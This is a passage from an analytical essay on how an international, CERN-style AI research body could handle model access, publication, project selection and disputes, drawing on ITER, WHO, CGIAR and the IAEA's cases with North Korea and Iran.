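Access to models is harder to guarantee because companies own the best ones. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that visiting researchers might copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), work out how the company built it, or clone it through its outputs, which is called distillation. A laboratory founded partly to investigate distillation could therefore be accused of doing it.

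Different kinds of research need different levels of access. Ho and colleagues noted that researchers can develop tests of a model's abilities, or try to make it misbehave, by sending it prompts through the developer's ordinary interface. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but an older, less sensitive model is often enough. A founding agreement could therefore guarantee interface access to current models and supervised access to the weights of older ones, which companies would probably resist less than a demand for full access. If the agreement guaranteed no access, a developer could close the body's account after an unwelcome finding.

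### Who may use the results

CERN's Convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and to have "no concern with work for military requirements". The two rules support each other, because secret weapons work is difficult in a laboratory that makes all its results public. Neither rule stops a government from later using the published physics for military purposes. The Convention also lets members withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

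Open publication suits particle physics, where results such as measurements of the Higgs boson are hard to misuse, but it would suit an AI body less well. A paper on detecting distillation could help people copy models without being caught, and research on tracing cyberattacks could help attackers hide. The ban on military work is also harder to apply to AI, which has both civilian and military uses. A more workable rule might be to publish by default, but let a small panel delay the release of specific details for a fixed period if it gives its reasons in writing.

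The founding agreement also has to specify who owns inventions. Otherwise, members have a reason to keep their best ideas out of the common laboratory and patent them at home. ITER's members allow one another to use the project's inventions in publicly funded fusion research without payment. Ho and colleagues suggested that an AI laboratory should publish its safety findings for everyone, while members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This would give outsiders a reason to join, but they could object that too few of the laboratory's findings count as safety.

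### The Acheson-Lilienthal argument

Another reason to give the body its own laboratory comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling nuclear technology. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. Nations would keep the less dangerous work, under licence.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers policing other people's work, and inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected and might not recognise a new route to a bomb. The authority therefore had to be a leader in nuclear research itself. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version of the plan to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it, so nobody tested the argument in the form the consultants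 intended.

The point about knowledge applies fairly well to AI. Someone who has distilled a model knows what traces the process leaves and how a competent laboratory would hide them. But recognising misuse doesn't always require leading the field. Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' most advanced models without training competing ones. The body would need researchers who can reproduce a suspected technique on a smaller scale, which costs much less than keeping up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

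The 1946 plan also had an advantage that an AI body would lack. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so discovering a secret national one would have been enough to raise the alarm. Thousands of companies and universities lawfully train AI models, so an inspector would learn very little from finding one that does.

### Proposals for an AI institute

The proposals differ most in who would choose the research. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University designed a Multilateral AI Research Institute for the United States and like-minded allies. Member governments would set broad priorities, and an independent academic committee would then select projects from competing proposals. Governments would have no say over individual projects or results, which would make it hard for any one of them to suppress an unwelcome finding.

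Other parts of the design would give the United States and the donors a lot of influence. The institute would be at an American university, and Washington would choose the first partners. The proposal also recommends that the United States select the chair, though members could choose to rotate the post. Members would contribute according to their resources, but this money would mainly cover running costs. Most projects would need further support from governments, companies, universities or foundations, so the committee could approve a project that then found no sponsor. The institute was still at an exploratory stage in 2023, according to Ho and colleagues.

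Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions, including two that would study or develop AI models. Their AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and give them computing power and model access to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. They doubted whether it should draw safety researchers away from the companies, where those researchers can see how developers build the systems, so they suggested joint appointments. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that would otherwise go without. They were not sure that it could spread powerful technology widely without also spreading its dangerous uses.

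The most detailed recent plan is a European one. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. A board of member states would have final control. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing systems. Unlike CERN's Council, the member states' board would leave much of the choice of projects to programme directors. This arrangement is modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives its managers money and wide freedom to back ideas. The laboratory could change course quickly, but a member state that disliked a programme would have less chance to object before the money was spent.

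The first members would be EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and membership tiers would protect sensitive technology as others joined. Max Reddel, who co-wrote the plan, later told Swissinfo that a bigger group would be more successful. Zhang and colleagues wanted to start with a few close allies because negotiating with many countries takes longer. Both could be right if a small group writes the rules and leaves room for others. But later members would then join an organisation whose agenda they had not helped to set, which is one of the complaints about WAICO.

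European governments have since started a smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. It will be a non-profit laboratory working on open science, with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

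Companies therefore seem to be providing most of the initial cash, and they will probably want some influence over how it is spent. The governments' main contribution is a planned 100 million hours a year of computing time on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. This equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the hours come from national supercomputers in several countries, the laboratory will face some of ITER's difficulties.

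### What would be left for a public body to direct?

Critics can object that private laboratories already have the researchers, the chips and the best models, so a body founded by states would have very little to direct. CERN never had this problem, because physicists who want to study the highest-energy collisions have to use its collider, and no company offers access to a better one.

The figures mostly support the critics. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of building CERN's Large Hadron Collider at about $4.75 billion. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. In 2024, xAI had about 100,000 chips in a single data centre, nearly nine times what the new European laboratory expects to have. The EU has a €30 billion plan for up to seven very large AI data centres, but only about €1 billion was committed when bidding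 opened in July, and the chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). Even CERN has turned to a private company for help, agreeing in October to develop AI models with Mistral, according to the Dutch physics institute Nikhef (*CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2026).

Petropoulos and colleagues replied that the richest laboratory does not always win. They pointed to DeepSeek, which had built a strong model with comparatively few resources, and argued that new training methods had given newcomers an opening. This was a reasonable point in early 2025, but the example is weaker now because DeepSeek is one of the companies accused of distilling American models. If the accusation is even partly true, DeepSeek's success depended on other companies' spending.

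The body would do better to choose research that does not require the largest model. Companies have little reason to build tools and standards that their rivals and foreign governments would trust, such as a test for distillation, a method of tracing attacks or a common format for incident evidence. Much of this work needs only interface access, older models or models whose weights anyone can download. A few hundred good researchers could make progress on it with far less than €30 billion.

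States can also use the law to secure access to models that they cannot afford to buy. The coalition's treaty could oblige each member to require its developers to give the body's researchers this access, with safeguards against copying. Which models this covered would depend on which states joined. A European coalition could cover Mistral, but it would need the United States to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China to cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

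Having both would be difficult. If Chinese scientists worked in a shared laboratory that ran on American chips, Washington might treat their access as the kind of remote use it restricted in November. The coalition would then have to negotiate an exemption, buy less capable chips or keep Chinese researchers off the machines. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that plans modelled on organisations founded decades ago often take too little account of how much international politics has changed. CERN's founders chose a field with few military secrets and built a machine their scientists could not find anywhere else in Europe. An AI body could copy CERN's voting and funding rules and still lack both advantages.

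## How should it choose which projects benefit the world most?

A coalition that tells its AI body to fund "globally beneficial" research leaves most of the choice open, because members could mean the projects with the largest total benefit, those that do most for the worst off, or those that no single state would pay for. Each government will probably prefer the meaning that suits the project it already wants, so it is safer to agree on the meaning before anyone proposes a project.

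### What "globally beneficial" can mean

To maximise total benefit, the body would add up each project's gains to everyone, rich or poor, and pick the project with the largest sum. This method favours general-purpose tools, such as a biology model that helps researchers everywhere design drugs, because small gains to billions of people make a large total.

Which project benefits the world most can depend on whether benefit is measured in dollars or in well-being. Suppose one project is worth $10 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people, and another is worth $90 a year to each of the poorest 800 million. The first is worth more in dollars, $80 billion a year compared with $72 billion. But the second almost certainly adds more to well-being, since $90 is a month's income for someone who lives on $3 a day, and most people in rich countries would hardly notice $10.

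A body that put the worst off first would choose the second project regardless of the total benefits. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. He declined to apply this rule between countries, but Charles Beitz and others have applied it that way. Under a strict reading of the rule, a tiny gain for the very poorest outweighs a huge gain for people only slightly better off, so many philosophers prefer to give the worst off extra weight instead of absolute priority.

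Under this meaning, the body would favour AI projects such as a diagnostic model that runs on a cheap phone in a clinic without a radiologist. Ho and colleagues gave several reasons why companies might not supply such tools. The companies' models may lack the right languages or work badly in some places, and their prices may be too high. Companies may also restrict deep access to protect their secrets, which stops other people from adapting the models. Even with access to a model, the clinic would also need trained staff, a reliable connection and somewhere to send patients who turn out to be ill.

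There are other goods that no single state will fund. Suppose a shared set of AI safety tests costs €100 million and is worth €10 million to each of 40 members. The total benefit would be €400 million, but no member will pay €100 million for a benefit of €10 million, so the tests will not exist unless the members share the cost. Economists call such a good a public good if one country's use leaves no less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out.

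On this view, the body should count only the benefit it adds. If a company would have released a similar biology model a year later anyway, the body has added one year of use, which may be worth much less than the model itself.

### How existing bodies choose

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of the pathogens that most need research before the next epidemic. Its *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024) describes how more than 200 scientists from 54 countries drew up the latest list. They worked in 29 groups, 28 for families of viruses and one for bacteria, and first removed pathogens with very little epidemic potential. Each scientist then answered a questionnaire alone, saw the group's anonymised answers, and could revise their own after a discussion. This process, called the Delphi method, makes it harder for one forceful expert to sway the rest. The scientists also rated each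 remaining pathogen's risk from 1 to 5, based on how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether treatments or vaccines exist.

A final committee of the groups and additional experts met in May 2024 to settle the list. It could adjust the groups' recommendations, and it reconsidered some pathogens that had been left out despite scoring similarly to the chosen ones. WHO had published earlier lists in 2017 and 2018. It revises the list "as needs arise" rather than on a fixed cycle, according to its *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts*.

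The scientists were wary of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the pathogens they already know because data on them already exist. They therefore recommended some research on every pathogen family, including those they rated low risk. An AI body could copy this by reserving part of its budget for risks that nobody has ranked yet.

WHO's list does not come with a budget. *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* (WHO, 2026) reported that WHO's partners have since turned the list into research plans for ten virus families and a group of bacteria, with institutions in Brazil, India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the leaders. Speakers at the launch still had to appeal for money.

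CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres that works mainly for poorer countries, does attach money to its choices. Its writing teams drafted 13 proposals for 2025–30. CGIAR gave them a template for analysing comparative advantage, meaning the work that CGIAR is better placed to do than other organisations (CGIAR, 2025). This is fairly close to asking what the body adds.

An independent science council received the proposals on 27 September 2024 and returned its reviews on 15 November, according to CGIAR's *Portfolio 2025* (2024). A partnership board agreed to the proposals ten days later, and the System Council, where funders hold most of the votes, approved them in December. The reviewers had also commented on a draft of the overall plan, but the ten days between their reviews and the board's agreement left very little time to redesign a programme after a bad review.

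CGIAR reviews the budget every year, so it can move money without rewriting the whole portfolio. However, the portfolio covers only pooled funding, which is about 30% of the total according to the *Review of 2025-30 Portfolio* by ISDC, CGIAR's science council. Individual funders direct most of the rest. A research centre that fails to persuade the System Council can therefore still find a sponsor.

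European physicists use a longer process to choose their next big machine. The latest round drew more than 260 written submissions, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). A working group sent questions to each project's backers, shared its preliminary findings with other physicists, and then assessed the proposed colliders against nine criteria. The European Strategy Group, which includes a scientist from every member state and the heads of the main national laboratories, used the submissions and the assessment to write recommendations for CERN's Council to decide on. CERN's *European Strategy Group (ESG)* puts the cycle at about five years, but the Council adopted its strategies in 2006, 2013, 2020 and 2026.

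The CERN Council approved the latest European strategy for particle physics in May as a "scientific vision". The *Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) leaves the decision on building the preferred machine, a circular collider that would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, until 2028. This lets scientists rank projects on merit before their governments argue over the cost.

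| | Who proposes | Who scores or reviews | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's priority pathogens | Expert groups, starting from a catalogue of virus families | The members of each group, separately at first | A final advisory committee | As needs arise (2017, 2018, 2024) |
| CGIAR's portfolio | CGIAR's writing teams | An independent science council | The System Council, once a board agrees | Every few years, with a yearly budget review |
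| European Strategy for Particle Physics | Physicists and laboratories | A preparatory group and working groups | CERN's Council, on the Strategy Group's proposal | Every six or seven years in practice |

Even this careful process led to a dispute over the rules. The Council had asked for a preferred collider and a ranked list of alternatives in case that collider proved unworkable. The Strategy Group's preferred alternative was a cut-down version of the same collider, about 15% cheaper. The group did not rank the other options, saying it did not yet know why the first choice might prove unworkable.

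List, Nakada and Stapnes (2025), in *First Reflections on the Recommendations of the European Strategy Group*, objected that nobody had submitted the cut-down version, so the working groups had never assessed it. They also said that the saving was only about half the uncertainty in the cost estimate, and that a first-stage linear collider would cost 7 to 9 billion francs. All three hold posts in a rival linear collider project, but their procedural point is good. The Council still adopted the strategy with the cut-down version as the preferred alternative.

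The working group's scores also show how one round can shape the next. The circular collider scored highest. In Accelerating News' *How do CERN’s future proposed flagship accelerator projects compare?*, the group's convenors said this reflected its recently completed feasibility study, which the 2020 strategy had recommended. An AI body that gave points for readiness would similarly favour projects it had funded in the previous round.

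A cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow for AI. A research plan adopted in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, would still be in force. CGIAR's combination of a long plan and yearly budgets looks more suitable, provided the body can also add urgent projects between reviews, as WHO can.

### How the scoring rule picks the winner

Suppose the body must choose between a diagnostic model, a general biology model and a shared set of safety tests. Its experts score each project from 0 to 10 on size of benefit, reach to poorer countries and safety from misuse. The last three columns give the weighted averages under different rules.

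| Project | Size | Reach | Safety | Equal weights | Weights of 70, 15 and 15% | Same weights, minimum of 5 on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8.00 | 6.90 | 6.90 |
| General biology model | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 8.35 | Excluded |
| Shared safety tests | 7 | 6 | 10 | 7.67 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

The same expert scores can produce different winners, depending on the rule the body uses to combine them. With equal weights, the diagnostic model wins. If size counts for 70%, the biology model wins with a score of 0.70 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.15 × 3 = 8.35. If the body keeps those weights but excludes any project that scores under 5 on safety, the safety tests win.

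Changing the weights by a few percentage points can change which project wins. If reach and safety equally split the weight not given to size, the diagnostic model wins when size counts for less than 50%. The safety tests win between 50% and about 54%, and the biology model wins above that. A chairperson who proposed 55% for size instead of 49% would sound reasonable but would change the winner.

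Members will therefore argue about the rule, and each can defend its preferred rule as the best for the world. A poorer state could ask for a minimum score of 7 on reach, which only the diagnostic model meets. A state whose companies sell biology software could ask for a heavy weight on size and no minimum. The chair's power over the order of votes matters less under a scoring system, but whoever writes the criteria gains a similar power.

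Real rankings can be more stable than this. Hasso-Agopsowicz, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying WHO global priority endemic pathogens for vaccine research and development (R&D)*, scored 26 pathogens on eight criteria, such as deaths among young children and contribution to drug resistance. They weighted the criteria using 273 survey responses from officials, doctors and other specialists working in 89 countries. They combined the top ten from each of WHO's six regions into a global list of 17, so that a disease could qualify by being serious in one part of the world. Thirteen of the 17 stayed on the list whichever criterion the researchers left out.

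The three AI projects fail the same test. With equal weights, the safety tests win if the body drops reach, and the biology model wins if it drops safety. Part of the reason is that the AI body in the example can fund only one of three projects, while WHO's list had room for 17 of 26 candidates. A body that picked several projects would have less to disagree about.

The survey also found that respondents' weights varied little with their region or their country's income. This is encouraging, but the respondents were mostly health specialists answering as individuals, and none had to protect a national chip industry.

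An AI body could copy the survey's method of asking respondents to choose between pairs of hypothetical pathogens, described by only two criteria at a time, so that they could not easily tilt the weights towards a favourite. *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2019) describes a trial in which the vaccine funder CEPI also separated weighting from scoring. Forty-four experts judged 18 vaccine proposals, while CEPI's scientific advisers provided the weights. An AI body could let its member governments agree on the weights before it invites proposals, and leave the scoring to scientists. Governments would still guess which weights suited them, but they could not be sure.

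### Sharing a benefit without sharing a danger

The biology model scores 3 on safety because knowledge that helps design a medicine can also help design a poison. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had altered a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Making such molecules is still difficult and dangerous, but a body that gave every member a model like this would also give them access to the designs.

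The body has good reason to favour defensive and safety research, because it can stop paying for a diagnostic model that disappoints but cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded the weights. States also tend to leave safety research to one another. Poorer countries could gain a lot from this work, since many have few specialists to protect their hospitals and power grids. Ho and colleagues suggested that an international body could use its own models to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure and to detect disinformation campaigns.

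Defensive research also carries risks. A model that helps engineers find flaws in a power grid's software can help an attacker find them too. Ho and colleagues warned that the systems best able to protect against dangerous AI may also be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. Even the safety tests in the example may not deserve their 10, because a thorough test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may need to contain some of the correct answers.

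Poorer states can reply that a safety screen has little effect on rich countries. American companies can build a biology model whether or not the body funds one, so rejecting the project mainly keeps the model from countries that depend on the body. The experts who decide what is too dangerous will also come largely from countries that already have the technology and may prefer to stay ahead, so safety could become a pretext for refusing access.

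Their suspicion has some historical basis. In the 1980s India asked to buy a powerful American Cray supercomputer. The United States feared India would use it for weapons research and would sell only a less powerful one, for weather forecasting and under safeguards. India started its own supercomputer programme in 1988 and had a working machine by 1991. The American fear was reasonable, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and tested more in 1998. But India also had good reason to conclude it could not rely on foreign suppliers for its civilian science.

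A fairer screen would count only the danger the body adds, just as a fair measure of benefit counts only the good it adds. If anyone can already download a similar model, withholding the body's version protects almost nobody, and the safety score should be higher. If the body's model is much more capable, or would reach laboratories with weak security, the low score is justified even though a few rich countries have something similar. The reviewers should judge what a model can do before they consider which country wants it, and publish their reasons. It would also help to follow WHO, which asked its experts to declare conflicts of interest and tried to include scientists from every region.

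The body could also redesign a project that fails the screen. For example, it could keep the biology model on its own computers and check who uses it and for what. The safety score might rise from 3 to 5, while reach falls from 6 to 4, because laboratories with poor connections could not use the model and nobody could adapt it freely to local diseases. With weights of 70, 15 and 15%, the total stays at 8.35. The model now meets the safety minimum and ranks above the safety tests. Most of the benefit remains, but poorer countries bear the loss of reach and have to trust the body not to cut them off.

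## How has the nuclear system handled disputes?

An AI body that handled accusations between states would have to find out what the accused state did and then get it to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has tried to do both for nuclear technology since 1957. Its inspectors have a good record of establishing the facts, sometimes against the wishes of powerful governments. Getting states to comply has been much harder, and the agency depends mainly on the UN Security Council to do it.

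The IAEA carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and let the IAEA check that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs. The agency calls these checks safeguards. Each country signs its own agreement, usually based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The country keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements.

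### Two tracks

The IAEA system has one track for disagreements about what a text means and another for accusations that a state has broken its obligations.

On the first track, Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute sends unsettled disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method. Members therefore consent to a court in advance, but only for a narrow set of questions. A dispute about a country's safeguards agreement can go to three arbitrators. The country and the agency each choose one, and those two choose the third. If either side fails to choose within 30 days, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint one. Two arbitrators must agree, and their decision binds both sides.

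Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out how accusations are handled. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back, and the members can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or force.

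The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's member states elect the other 22, taking geography into account. A simple majority of those voting can find a state in non-compliance, and no country has a veto.

Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board can act if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. The Board does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb, so a state that hides evidence strengthens the case against itself.

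Paragraph 22 keeps these findings out of arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, explain that the negotiators debated this and decided that arbitrators should not weaken the Board's power to judge non-compliance. Arbitration could also be too slow. Two stalled appointments could delay its start by 60 days, and a country with enough highly enriched uranium might need only weeks to turn it into material for a weapon. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand urgent action while an arbitration is under way.

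*Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited* argues that the IAEA, as a party to the safeguards agreement, should not decide alone that the other party has broken it. This objection is fair, since no independent judge reviews the findings of the IAEA's Board of Governors. But a state that could take every finding to arbitration could easily do so to gain time.

When Fisher and Mayhew wrote, neither the agency nor any state had used the arbitration clause. They think a request for arbitration would be highly political and the losing side's reputation would suffer. They suggest reserving the clause for disputes where nobody has yet alleged that material is missing, such as a long obstruction of inspectors' work.

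### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The government then declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. By July, the results of inspectors' samples no longer fitted that account. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel or the waste that supposedly came from the same work. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, or tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

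The United States gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures of a type usually used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, according to an account published by the United Nations. Waste samples from the sites could have shown how much plutonium the country had really made. North Korea refused access because the sites were military and because the agency was using a third party's intelligence. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt and that its own samples had first raised the doubts. The second reply was strong because it meant the agency's case did not depend on trusting Washington.

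On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which gives inspectors access beyond their routine visits. North Korea refused. The Board gave it a month to comply, and North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war" in response. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, about nine months after the first discrepancy appeared, the Board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in non-compliance, with China and Libya against.

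Under the standard agreement, North Korea could have asked arbitrators to decide whether the agency needed the extra access. But the Board had already declared access "essential and urgent" under paragraph 18, so North Korea would have had to open the sites anyway.

The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993 but imposed no sanctions. A year later, North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the fuel's history. In June 1994 the Board suspended all technical aid except medical projects. North Korea then had little more to lose by leaving the agency, and it left three days later.

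A visit by the former US president Jimmy Carter that month led to a bilateral deal, the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. Under it, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and related plants. The United States would arrange for two modern reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and supply fuel oil in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze.

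The IAEA had insisted that the scope of its inspections could not depend on political talks with a third party, but in practice the deal made it depend on them. North Korea did not have to comply fully with safeguards until it was due to receive key parts for the new reactors, which was years away, so the agency would have to wait for an answer to its original question about the plutonium. In return, the deal stopped known plutonium production for eight years, which was probably worth the delay.

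The arrangement collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and the oil deliveries stopped. By then the agency had held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), and it had never withdrawn its finding. North Korea cut the agency's seals and expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

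### Iran, 2005 to now

An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors soon found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran, so the Board waited until 2005 to make a formal finding.

| Date | What the Board decided on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance, but put off the report to the Security Council | 22 | 1 | 12 |
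| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demanded information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China abstained in 2005 when the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in non-compliance, but in 2006 they voted to report Iran to the Security Council. They then let the Council impose several rounds of sanctions, which helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. By 2025 both were voting against Western resolutions on Iran at the IAEA. Those resolutions passed anyway, but Russia and China can veto resolutions in the Security Council.

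The 2025 finding concerned undeclared nuclear material at old sites. On the day of the finding, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June. That morning Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, so the inspection never took place. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

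Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes. By November 2025, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). Then the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. Iran has not told the agency what happened to that uranium.

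In June the Board called access "essential and urgent", as Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. The phrase comes from paragraph 18, which the Board had also used against North Korea.

Iran's defence also resembles North Korea's. Iran argues that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification, but only within a wider diplomatic agreement. The IAEA's answer has hardly changed since 1993. Its June report said that Iran cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances, as quoted in The Korea Times (2026).

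Iran has a better argument than North Korea had, because two governments bombed its facilities. Before these wars, Fisher and Mayhew pointed out that inspectors may be unable to verify anything in an active war zone, and that this alone should hardly count as cheating. But the bombing does not excuse Iran's silence about the uranium, since Iran could send the agency a report without letting anyone onto a bombed site. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited the Director General, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical obstacle now prevents inspections. In the quarter before the Board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

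### A dispute procedure with deadlines

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear work, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union lifted sanctions. The deal had a dispute procedure separate from the IAEA's. Any party could start it by complaining that another was not keeping its commitments.

| Step | What happened | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Joint Commission, on which every party sat, tried to settle the complaint | 15 days, unless all agreed to extend |
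| 2 | The foreign ministers took it up, or a three-member advisory board gave a non-binding opinion, or both at once | 15 days; all could agree to give the ministers longer |
| 3 | The Joint Commission considered the advisory board's opinion | 5 days |
| 4 | A complainant that was still unsatisfied, and saw "significant non-performance", could stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both | None |
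| 5 | The Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days from the notification |

Without extensions, a complaint could go from the first meeting to renewed sanctions in 65 days. None of the first three steps produced a binding decision. They gave the parties time to negotiate, and the parties had reason to do so because the last step could restore sanctions.

The last step is known as snapback. A Security Council resolution normally needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member, so either Russia or China can block new sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, the Council would instead vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions, and the old sanctions would return automatically if it failed. The United States, Britain or France could therefore bring the sanctions back with a single veto, and Russia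 and China could not stop them. Both accepted this in 2015, when the sanctions were meant to end for good.

The United States was the first to demand snapback, in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. They had offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September, the resolution to continue sanctions relief received only four votes, so it failed without a veto. Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions by six months, but their proposal failed by the same margin on 26 September. The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

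Russia, China and Iran called this unlawful, arguing that the Europeans had lost the right to enforce the deal by skipping the earlier steps and failing to deliver the trade it promised. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, because it required only a notification from a participant that *believed* there was significant non-performance. But the complaint about the skipped steps had some basis, since the deal asked for good-faith efforts to use them and the 2020 process had run for years without a result. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a notification was valid.

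As a result, Western governments treat the UN sanctions on Iran as binding, while Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia and China also reject the revived committee meant to oversee the sanctions and have blocked its work, as Kossaify (2026) reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

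Snapback restored the sanctions without a vote, but renewing the mandate of the experts who monitor them still required one. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal, although 11 members voted in favour. The General Assembly debated the veto two weeks later, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot overturn a veto. An AI treaty with an automatic penalty would also need its monitoring to continue automatically.

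### Why findings lasted longer than remedies

The IAEA has reported unwelcome facts to every side. It found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration, and China's vote against the Board's resolution did not change that finding. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, and later found no such programme. After the United States left the Iran deal, the agency kept confirming that Iran was keeping to its limits, until Iran began to break them in 2019.

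The clearest test came in December 2015, when every party to the new nuclear deal with Iran wanted to close the old questions about Iranian weapons research. The IAEA's final assessment, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes, still concluded explicitly that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The IAEA's Board closed the file despite this finding.

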